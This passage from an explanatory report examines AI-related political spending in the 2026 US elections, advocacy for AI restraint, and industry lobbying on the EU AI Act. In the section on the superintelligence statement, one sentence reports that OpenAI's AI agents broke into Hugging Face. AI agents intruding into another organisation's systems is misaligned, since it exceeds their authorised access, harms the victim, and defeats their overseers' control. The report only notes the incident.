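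Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later to support stronger safeguards. It also has a committee for each party, called "Jobs and Democracy" and "Defending Our Values". Much of their money comes from a nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors. Anthropic has given the nonprofit $40 million, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself.

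Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic barred the nonprofit Public First from using the company's first $20 million to influence federal elections, and Sledge reports that Anthropic's giving carries this condition. However, news reports often treat Public First's campaign spending as Anthropic's money. The gifts could have helped Public First's campaigning indirectly. Tax rules generally require a nonprofit of this kind to keep campaigning below half of its spending, so each dollar it spends on educating the public allows it to spend almost another dollar from other donors on elections.

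Two smaller groups also formed. Meta started its own super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, partly to counter state regulation of AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). In June 2026, two Democratic operatives formed Guardrails Alliance to oppose Leading the Future. Its backers include union members and AI safety researchers (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026).

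Published spending totals for the two main networks differ by tens of millions of dollars, mostly because they count different things. Super PACs must report what they spend urging people to vote for or against a federal candidate. Citation Needed found that Leading the Future spent $37.3 million in this way across 50 races. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit gives a total of at least $54 million, which probably includes overheads and state campaigns, such as the $2 million or more the network spent on Florida's race for governor.

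Public First says it spent more than $63 million, but UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports that CNBC counted about $39 million in federal campaign spending by 20 October for all the groups that favour stronger safeguards. Adding up every committee's outlays would also count some money twice, because one of Public First's committees passed nearly all of the $4.4 million it spent to its two sister committees.

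The federal campaign figures are the safest to use because outsiders can check them. They show that all AI super PACs together spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). In the same elections, Fairshake spent $166 million and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

### Advertisements that left out AI

Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns by committees in the Leading the Future and Public First networks and found that they often did not mention AI. One of Leading the Future's first advertisements, in December 2025, called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "Trump conservative" and referred to American technology investment, but did not mention AI directly. A later one called him a "MAGA warrior", while the same network praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against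 MAGA". Public First's committees also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience.

A voter who sees such an advertisement learns nothing about the candidate's position on AI, so a win does not show that voters share that position. But the candidate can easily find out who paid for the advertisement, so a network can earn a lawmaker's gratitude without making AI an election issue. This should suit the industry if Culpepper is right that business does best when few voters are following the issue.

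Voters sometimes learned that the AI industry was funding election advertisements even when the advertisements didn't mention AI. AP's *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in Illinois* (2026) reports that the industries' advertisements in the state's Democratic primaries only occasionally alluded to AI or crypto, but the spending became a major controversy.

### The Alex Bores primary

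In November 2025, Leading the Future promised to keep Bores out of Congress because of his work on New York's RAISE Act. He was one of several Democrats running for an open House seat in Manhattan, where the Democratic nominee is almost certain to win.

Think Big later spent about $8.2 million against him. Leading the Future's network reported no spending against any other candidate, so it punished one opponent rather than the few in the Fairshake model.

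Counts of the money spent for Bores vary. In the week of the vote, Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* put it at more than $18 million, including about $12 million from Public First. Later counts put Public First's spending at about $15 million, probably because its committees had not reported all their spending in June. Bores's main opponent, Assemblymember Micah Lasher, had no large AI donor, but a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him. In all, outside groups spent more than $36 million on the primary.

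Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act himself, won on 23 June with about 39 percent of the vote to Bores's 35. In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

Many observers thought the attacks had helped Bores. Weigel wrote that November that Bores was far from the front of the race when Leading the Future named him as its first target, and that this boosted his campaign. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026), published the day before the vote, argued that he had gained support after the network attacked him. The attacks let him run as the AI industry's opponent, and they led other groups to spend more than twice as much defending him.

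Leading the Future did not celebrate his defeat. Nathan Calvin, who worked on SB 1047 and now works at the advocacy group Encode, suggested in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the network knew it had not caused the loss. But Calvin and Carson both wanted other politicians to believe that attacks like this fail. Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Politico that they were spinning an embarrassing loss.

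Both sides could be partly right. The threat in November may have brought Bores publicity and donors, and the advertisements that followed may have cost him votes. The margin was about four points, so either effect could have been large enough to matter. Lasher also had the endorsements of Governor Hochul and the retiring congressman, and observers had expected him to win.

The network gained little on policy, even if its money decided the race. Lasher supports a moratorium on data centres, which Bores did not support. Dean Ball, a critic of AI regulation who was about to join OpenAI, said it wasn't crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores.

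### Wins in safe seats

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress in November and 41 won, according to an NDTV Profit count published when two of the races were still undecided. Public First backed 17 and 10 won. These win rates of 85 and 59 percent don't show that Leading the Future had more influence.

Suppose a network backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning and eight who each have a 40 percent chance. It should expect about 41 wins even if its money has no effect (40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.4 = 41.2). The win rate therefore doesn't measure the network's influence, which depends on how many of the 48 would have lost without its help.

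Leading the Future favoured safe seats. It spent about $10 million on the general election, roughly half of it on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, and most of the rest in races its candidates were expected to win. Graham's seat had looked safe too, since Trump had carried the state by 18 points. When it became doubtful, American Mission and a new affiliate, Building the Future, spent about $5 million to help her keep it. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". American Mission also spent more than $500,000 each on two House candidates who lost, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana.

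These defeats are weak evidence that AI money hurts candidates. Democrats did well across the country, and most Republicans in close races lost regardless of which AI network had backed them. In Florida's 25th district, Public First's Republican committee spent nearly $1.6 million helping Scott Singer in his primary, about five times what Think Big spent on the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won in November. Guardrails Alliance spent at least $1 million opposing Flint and a California Democrat, Jimmy Gomez. Both lost, but Flint, at least, might have lost anyway.

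### The retreat after the primaries

The networks had planned to do more in the autumn. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's analysis of federal records. Leading the Future still had $34 million at its last filing before the election and ended the cycle with just over $20 million.

Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which opposes corporate influence in politics, told MarketWatch that candidates no longer wanted the network's support because AI had become so unpopular. Leading the Future gave a different reason, saying that money is more effective in primaries, where it can make a candidate's name known and shape their approach to AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

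Research on campaigns supports that second explanation. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. Campaigns contacted a random set of voters, for example by leaflet or phone, and researchers compared their choices with those of voters who were not contacted. On average, contact had no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Most voters had already settled on a party. Campaigns could persuade people more easily in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party and many are unfamiliar.

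Few of those experiments tested television advertising, which made up much of the super PACs' campaigning, so their money could have had a somewhat larger effect. Still, a network that wanted to influence who sits in Congress had good reason to spend early, whatever voters thought of AI.

The network's donors had also become less reliable. Brockman cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the network's campaigning. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October and said he would not give again. Stan reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

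### What the money may have bought

Even if the money changed few results, it may have bought access to the winners. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) tested whether donors get more access. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members who had donated to political campaigns, but told only a random selection of the offices that they were donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors.

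Offices were randomly chosen to receive this information, so the difference could not have come from donors seeking out lawmakers who already agreed with them. But the experiment measured meetings, and a lawmaker can meet a donor and then vote the other way. It also involved ordinary donors, so it did not test how lawmakers receive someone who has paid for $1 million of advertising, though presumably the reception is at least as good.

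Several winners kept their distance from the AI super PACs that had supported them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation that the network's donors oppose. Public First also ran advertisements for him, citing his apparent opposition to federal preemption. McAdams, who received about $1.1 million in support from Leading the Future, called for "federal guardrails" after he won. That is close to the network's own stated position, which favours guardrails as long as they are national.

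Other winners sounded closer to the network's position. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat whom it supported with nearly $600,000, stressed the need to protect American innovation in any federal law. He may already have held that view, since the network picks candidates partly for their views. It chose Representative Obernolte partly for his, and called him a proven legislative champion in Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. A few weeks after his primary, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government suspend a dangerous model.

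Access is more useful for blocking a law than for passing one, because a bill's opponents need to win at only one veto point. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, reminded supporters of regulation that they would need 60 votes in the Senate. The network's spending could therefore still help it block laws in 2027, even though its riskiest bets lost in 2026.

### Did the threat work?

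Leading the Future attacked Bores partly to influence other politicians. Kovacevich told Rogelberg the message was that anyone who led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input would become a target. Election results don't show when a legislator responds by quietly dropping a bill, so a super PAC that lost every contested race could still have deterred dozens of people.

The threat looks weaker than it did in November 2025. Someone familiar with the network's strategy told Politico it was unlikely to run another negative campaign like the one against Bores. The $20 million it has left would pay for only two more of that size. Public First has shown it will spend heavily to defend a politician under attack, and Carson said he would welcome another such fight. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote AI laws in Colorado and California, both won House seats with Public First's support,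 and Leading the Future did not report spending against either. Doug Fiefia won his primary in Utah after criticising AI super PACs throughout the campaign.

Legislators could conclude from New York that it is safer to vote for an AI safety bill than to write one. Lasher co-sponsored the same law as Bores, but Leading the Future did not attack him, perhaps because he was less closely identified with the law. If enough legislators left the writing to others, fewer bills would be introduced, even in a legislature where most members supported regulation.

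Researchers could look for this effect by comparing state legislators who were about to run for Congress with colleagues who were not. If the threat worked, the first group should have sponsored fewer AI bills after November 2025 than their earlier records would suggest. The number of state AI bills rose in 2026, so the threat did not stop legislators in general, though many of the new bills were narrower. Leading the Future says it will spend again in 2028.

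## How have advocates of restraint organised outside elections?

Advocates of restraint have also written bills, briefed individual legislators, collected signatures from famous people and campaigned against data centres town by town. The local campaigns have won most often, but they limit only where companies can build, so companies can still train and release whatever models they like.

### Writing bills

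In California, an outside group can sponsor a bill, meaning it helps a legislator write the text and find votes. Encode, which Sneha Revanur started as a teenager in 2020, sponsored SB 1047 along with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a research nonprofit. The bill would have imposed safety duties backed by large fines, but the governor vetoed it. Encode then sponsored SB 53 with other groups. That bill became law, though it mostly requires disclosure.

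A group that sponsors a bill helps shape the text that everyone else then tries to amend, which is a large advantage if the group is small. The group can't protect that text afterwards, because the legislator decides which amendments to accept.

### Briefing legislators one by one

ControlAI, a British nonprofit, wants governments to ban superintelligence, by which it means autonomous AI systems powerful enough to outcompete humanity. It began by asking British lawmakers to sign a milder statement. The statement cites experts' warnings about extinction, calls superintelligent systems a threat to national and global security, and asks the UK to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI.

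García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* recounts how the campaign grew. ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament, and the staffers and MPs who first saw the statement predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to find. Once there were 40 or 50, they began introducing colleagues, and lawmakers found it easier to sign something that people they trusted had already signed.

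By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed, according to lgonza's Effective Altruism Forum post *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* Of these, 93 sat in the UK Parliament and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three full-time staff briefed lawmakers. Nearly half of the lawmakers who were not already supporters signed after a meeting.

The post compares ControlAI's campaign with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, won 246 supporters in about five and a half years, or fewer than four a month, while ControlAI won about eight a month. But members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI wrote the post, as they disclose. The campaigns also asked for different things, and lawmakers who agree to a meeting may already be sympathetic.

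A signature also commits a lawmaker to very little. In March 2026, 11 MPs proposed an amendment, written with ControlAI's help, that would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The government later rejected the idea of such a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government declined, but *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it was considering narrower measures on national security. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’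 AI* notes that bills from individual MPs, like Sobel's, rarely become law without the government's help because they get so little parliamentary time.

ControlAI mostly briefed backbenchers, while companies concentrated on the ministers who could help a bill pass. From the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers are supposed to meet companies, so the imbalance doesn't prove improper influence, but it suggests that ControlAI could keep adding signatures without reaching the ministers who make the decisions.

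Friends of the Earth overcame this problem in Britain with a campaign for a binding climate law, which it began in 2005. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, more than 100 organisations joined, and 412 MPs signed a motion in favour. The government announced a bill within 18 months, and it became law in 2008. ControlAI has the support of only about 47 MPs, and its British subscribers had sent a little over 10,000 emails by May 2026. Friends of the Earth also started with an issue that most politicians already accepted as real.

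With little more than one full-time person in the United States, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices in about nine months. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, writes that the group gave offices in both parties a draft bill that would ban superintelligence but let other AI development continue (*Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*).

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced stricter legislation. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would also pause the training of any system that uses at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold, until a new federal department had hired staff and written safety rules. Both versions went to committees.

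### A statement many people could sign

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and a scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* lists AI pioneers, Nobel laureates, policymakers and faith leaders among its supporters. The signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

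So many different kinds of people could sign the call because it was so short. It left open who would decide when scientists had reached consensus and what to do about a country that refused to stop, both of which a law would have to settle.

The British and American bills came almost a year later. The letter may have helped by showing politicians that the idea had respectable supporters in both parties. But the bills also followed months of briefings by ControlAI, and AI agents from OpenAI had broken into the company Hugging Face that summer, so it's hard to say how much the letter contributed.

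### Forty towns against data centres

Campaigns against data centres had won some concessions by 2025. *Local Governments are Learning How to Negotiate With Data Center Developers* (Jordan and Stoll, 2025) describes how residents of Prince George's County, Maryland, gathered more than 20,000 signatures and got a 180-day pause on new proposals. In Tucson, Arizona, the city council voted unanimously to oppose a $3.6 billion Amazon project after months of protest, although the vote did not necessarily end it.

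On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided about 40 local measures and sided against the industry almost every time. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* counts 41 measures, with voters favouring limits in 40. NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted for restrictions, and FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy's count of 44 restrictive measures. Some of the difference may be because some towns voted on several questions. Wilmington, Ohio, for example, rejected four zoning changes.

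Ohio had the most ballot measures on data centres. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that a coalition called Conserve Ohio helped more than a dozen communities write theirs. Trenton banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of electricity, with 80 percent in favour. Piqua banned data centres altogether and removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved one for Meta, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. Conserve Ohio now wants to put a 25-megawatt limit in the state constitution in 2027.

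Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) repeats a campaign group's claim that companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group had a reason to exaggerate, but the results were so lopsided that the industry evidently couldn't win with money. One reason may be that citizens, rather than officials, started more than half of the measures. To stop one of these, a company had to persuade voters instead of a committee chair or governor.

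The measures will restrain companies less than the vote totals suggest. Many apply only to projects above a certain size or only for a limited time, and state law often protects projects that officials have already approved. National Law Review adds that existing data centres may be able to charge higher rents because they will face fewer new competitors. This resembles the effect Stigler described, although here the industry opposed the rules that may benefit some of its members.

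### Do unlikely allies help?

Conservative and religious groups such as the Alliance for a Better Future have also campaigned for limits on AI. Their support matters because Republican senators may listen more readily to a church or a parents' group than to an AI safety organisation from San Francisco.

Political scientists have studied whether such mixed alliances work. In *Strange Bedfellows* (2017), Robin Phinney examined lobbying on US social policy, including the 1996 welfare reform, and argued that groups representing poor people, which have little money, can gain influence by working with very different partners, because the mix shows legislators that a proposal has broad support. In *When Diversity Works* (2019), Wiebke Marie Junk studied coalitions on 50 policy issues in five European countries. She found that diverse coalitions did better on issues that attracted much attention,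 but had no advantage on obscure ones.

Neither study covers AI, and neither was an experiment. Groups choose their partners and their issues, so a broad coalition may form because a proposal is already likely to succeed. Junk measured whether groups got the outcome they wanted, which they might have got anyway.

If Junk's finding carries over, a broad alliance should be most useful in a public fight, such as the one over the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. It would be less useful when officials are defining a "covered model" or writing audit standards, since few people follow those decisions and most of the allies have nothing to say about them. Uniting against the moratorium was also easier than passing a law would be, because the allies only had to agree on what they opposed and not on the text of a bill.

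### The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

On 19 November 2026 two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran, launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Seven of its other 26 founding members are Republicans, despite the White House's opposition to regulating AI (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Three of the seven represent Utah, where the White House had helped stop Fiefia's bill.

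*Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) announces a caucus that plans to endorse bipartisan bills, connect congressional offices with outside experts and arrange briefings after serious AI incidents. The caucus is an informal group and can't pass or block anything by itself. Its expert contacts and briefings could make offices less dependent on companies for facts, but AI developers will be among those giving the briefings.

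The members disagree about how far to go. Casar and another founding member, Yassamin Ansari, want to pause advanced AI development, while Whitesides has called the choice between doing nothing and banning AI a false one. The caucus also includes Obernolte and Trahan, who haven't agreed on whether the FRONTIER Act should override stricter state laws.

### Same opponent, different demands

Ohio voters mostly complained about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and secretive officials. Angela Huffman, who helped organise the campaign in Upper Sandusky, told reporters she doesn't oppose AI in general. Companies could satisfy many of the people angry with them without accepting any limit on frontier development.

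| Complaint | What a company could offer | Effect on frontier models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity bills | Pay for its own power supply | None, beyond a higher cost |
| Harm to children | Restrict chatbots for minors | Little or none |
| Lost jobs | Pay for retraining | None |
| Catastrophic risk | Accept limits on training or release | Direct |

The industry has already started making such offers. After the November votes, a data centre trade group announced a voluntary pledge to be more open, invest in communities and avoid straining local power and water supplies. If companies keep promises like these, many local campaigners may have no reason to continue.

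Local limits could still affect frontier development if enough places adopted them. A 25-megawatt cap rules out the largest data centres, and a developer that can't build them can't train as large a model. But a company that loses a vote in one town can look for a site in another, so the limits would have to cover most of the suitable sites in the country, and perhaps abroad.

A compromise may also give one ally what it wants at another's expense. The June 2026 draft in Congress offered safety groups federal audits, but artists and publishers would have lost California's law on disclosing training data. According to Saxena, the draft would also have overridden parts of California's law on marking AI-generated content.

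García Martínez advises campaigners to decide early which parts of a policy are essential and to concede the rest. This is harder in a coalition, because a provision that one member considers minor may be the only reason another joined. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat in the caucus, said that disclosure and outside audits already appeal to both large developers and safety advocates. A coalition that looks for the easiest agreement will therefore probably settle for measures like these, which are among the weakest forms of restraint.

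### Who pays, and who gets a subpoena

Because Public First relies on Anthropic's money, opponents can easily say that it serves one company's interests. Critics make the same accusation about groups with weaker links to Anthropic. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), a partisan opinion piece, attacks ControlAI because its backer Jaan Tallinn led an early investment in Anthropic. But Anthropic would gain little from the Sanders bill, which would stop it from training new frontier models too. The accusation is more plausible when a group supports rules that Anthropic already follows and its competitors don't.

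OpenAI has used the courts to look into who supports its critics. In 2025 it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, NBC News reported that October. OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit in which Elon Musk challenged its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. Nathan Calvin of Encode said that a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to his home while legislators were still debating SB 53, and that it asked for his private messages about the bill.

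Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side in the case. He said the company wanted to know who was funding Encode and whether it was working with Musk, and that such requests were normal in a lawsuit. Encode denied that Musk funded it.

Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about Musk better than it does for the request for messages about a state bill. It also fits Encode better than the Midas Project, a small watchdog that received a subpoena although it had taken no part in the case. The subpoena didn't stop SB 53, but whatever OpenAI intended, a nonprofit with a few employees has to spend time and perhaps money on lawyers to answer one, and its allies may become more careful about what they put in writing.

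## Did industry pressure weaken the EU AI Act?

Industry pressure probably weakened the AI Act twice. In 2023, two European start-ups helped persuade their governments to oppose binding rules for general-purpose models, and the final law contained fewer duties than the European Parliament had wanted. In 2026, the EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI, as companies had asked, but left the duties on general-purpose models in place.

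The high-risk rules cover systems such as those that analyse CVs, evaluate school exams or assess loan applications. The general-purpose rules apply to a model's developer regardless of how customers use the model, so they matter more for restraining frontier developers.

### Two start-ups and three governments

In June 2023 the Parliament voted to put obligations on the developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Spain, which chaired the Council's meetings that autumn, was working towards a tiered system with stricter requirements for more powerful models. Then France, Germany and Italy objected. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) quotes their joint position paper, in which they opposed any statutory regulation of foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Euractiv (2023) reported that the codes would have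 no sanctions at first.

France, Germany and Italy have about 47 percent of the EU's population, so with a fourth country's support they could have blocked the AI Act in the Council. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed their change of position to pressure from domestic AI companies and warned that it could jeopardise the entire Act.

The companies were Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, describes how they got access. Mistral started in April 2023 and had 22 employees. Within about two months its representatives had met the head of the Commission's digital department, and President Macron later hosted the company for dinner. Stanislas Polu, founder of another French start-up at the dinner, wrote that he had never before said something one week and seen the country's top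 leadership announce something based on it the next. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November, including some with Chancellor Scholz.

Aleph Alpha argued in lobbying papers obtained by the German campaign group LobbyControl that the AI Act should regulate the uses of AI models and not the models themselves. The German government adopted the same argument. Mistral's lobbyist, Cédric O, had called for more regulation in 2022, when he was France's digital minister. A year later he helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies said the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness.

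This is good evidence that the companies influenced the two governments, but the governments were also eager to listen. In April 2023, before most of the meetings, an internal German memo recommended making the economy ministry "visible" in AI because of the media coverage. Ministers who wanted a European rival to OpenAI might have opposed strict rules anyway.

The final Act, which negotiators agreed in December 2023, fell between the Parliament's proposal and the position of the three governments, which had wanted no statutory duties. It dropped most of the obligations that the Parliament had proposed, such as checks on fundamental rights, and required most developers only to be transparent about their models. But developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

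Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the result "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's founder said it was fine. The larger American companies benefited too. Corporate Europe Observatory cites the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, who reported that people involved in the talks saw the big companies' lobbying fade towards the end because Mistral was doing it for them. In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral. Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying, but the timing alone doesn't show that the two had an arrangement.

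The company's main asset was the hope that it would become a European champion, a form of structural power. With 22 employees, it could not have won by outspending others.

### The code of practice

The Act left much of the detail on general-purpose models to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from companies, academics and campaigners. Developers can sign the code to show how they will comply with the Act, while those that refuse must still comply and show it some other way.

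Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* objects that model developers had their own workshops with the drafters, while about 350 other organisations did not. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of those reportedly invited. The drafters needed the developers' expertise, but the separate workshops let companies make technical claims that nobody else in the room could challenge. The Act did not require the drafters to include civil society.

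On 3 July 2025, a week before the code of practice came out, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause on the main rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission refused publicly, and the duties on general-purpose models took effect on schedule on 2 August.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it apparently objected to the chapters on transparency and copyright. The companies that signed may have weakened the code until it was easy to follow, or the drafters may have asked mainly for things that careful developers already did. To know which explanation is closer to the truth, one would have to trace each change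 between drafts to the organisation that requested it.

### From a delay to a law

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. Its AI part would have delayed the high-risk rules, which were due to start in August 2026. According to CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*, the rules would have started six or twelve months after the Commission decided that companies had the standards or guidance needed to comply. Without that decision, they would have started at the end of 2027 for stand-alone systems and in August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices.

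The Parliament preferred fixed dates, and in March 2026 it voted 569 to 45 for them and for a ban on AI "nudifier" systems, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists 23 abstentions. The ban followed a scandal over xAI's Grok, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. The Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on 29 June. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the original high-risk deadline.

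Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compares companies' written requests with the Commission's proposals. The table below adds CCIA's request on computing power, which Armangau reports in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, and compares the requests and proposals with the final law. DigitalEurope, Dot Europe and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) are trade associations that represent large technology companies.

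| Issue | What companies asked for | What the Commission proposed | What became law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of high-risk duties | CCIA and DigitalEurope: at least 12 months after standards or guidance are ready | 6 or 12 months after the Commission finds them ready, with final deadlines in 2027 and 2028 | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 2 August 2028 for systems in products |
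| Registering a system that its developer considers exempt from the high-risk rules | DigitalEurope and Dot Europe: no duty to register | Delete the duty | Apparently kept in a changed form |
| Using sensitive personal data to correct bias | Google and ITI: allow it for all AI systems and general-purpose models | Allow it for all AI systems | Allowed for all AI systems where strictly necessary, with safeguards |
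| Duties on general-purpose models | Meta: pause the whole Act | No pause | No pause |
| Computing threshold for the strictest model duties | CCIA: raise it | No change | No change |
| Sexual deepfakes | No request quoted | No ban | Ban, with a deadline of 2 December 2026 |

The entry on registration is the least certain. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) describes the law as changing the registration requirement, which suggests that lawmakers did not delete it.

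The companies got most of what they wanted on high-risk systems. Stand-alone systems have 16 more months before the duties apply, and systems built into products have another year. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's announcement of the final vote, the law exempts machinery from direct application of the AI Act, but the Commission can add AI safety requirements to the machinery rules instead. The law also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

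The companies got much less on frontier models. *AI Act*, the European Parliament's summary of the changes, lists none to the duties on general-purpose models. Leaving the computing threshold alone arguably made the Act stricter over time. In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory counted only GPT-4 above it. Developers have since trained many larger models, and each falls under the strictest duties unless the EU raises the threshold. CCIA called the threshold "outdated" for this reason. The Commission can revise it without a new law, so CCIA may still get the change it wants.

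A match between a request and a proposal is weaker evidence of influence than the record of Anthropic's part in the SB 1047 amendments. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl were looking for matches and don't count the requests that failed. They also say insurers' lobbying seems to have mattered more than technology companies' lobbying for the separate proposal on automated decisions. The Business and Human Rights Centre, a nonprofit, invited Google, Meta and Microsoft to respond to the analysis, and its page on the dispute lists no response from any of them.

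### How much lobbying was there?

The same two groups compile most of the published figures on technology lobbying in Brussels. Both opposed the Omnibus and campaign for tighter limits on lobbying. Their figures come from the EU Transparency Register, where organisations declare their own spending. Outsiders can check the figures against the register, but they can't easily verify what the organisations actually spent.

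The technology industry declared spending €97 million a year on EU lobbying in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*. Euronews (2025) reported that the ten biggest spenders accounted for €49 million of the 2025 total. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) gives a total of €73 million, but it covers only the 23 companies and associations that declared at least €1 million each, so the lower total doesn't mean that spending fell. Meta declared more than €10 million, the most of any company in any industry.

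These amounts cover lobbying on every digital law, and the register is not very reliable. It is voluntary, and companies declare a range instead of an exact sum. LobbyControl uses the bottom of each range and suspects that many companies under-report. But when the two groups complained about suspicious entries across all industries in 2025, most of the errors turned out to be over-reporting. The resulting corrections came to €47.7 million, about 95 percent of which was spending that registrants reduced or that disappeared from the register. Only €2.45 million was spending that companies had left out. The groups have since removed 16 implausibly large entries from their own count.

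Meetings give a better idea of whom officials listened to. Technology lobbyists had 146 meetings with senior Commission officials and 232 with members of the Parliament in the first half of 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. That is about three meetings every working day. MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025) reports that AI was the most common subject.

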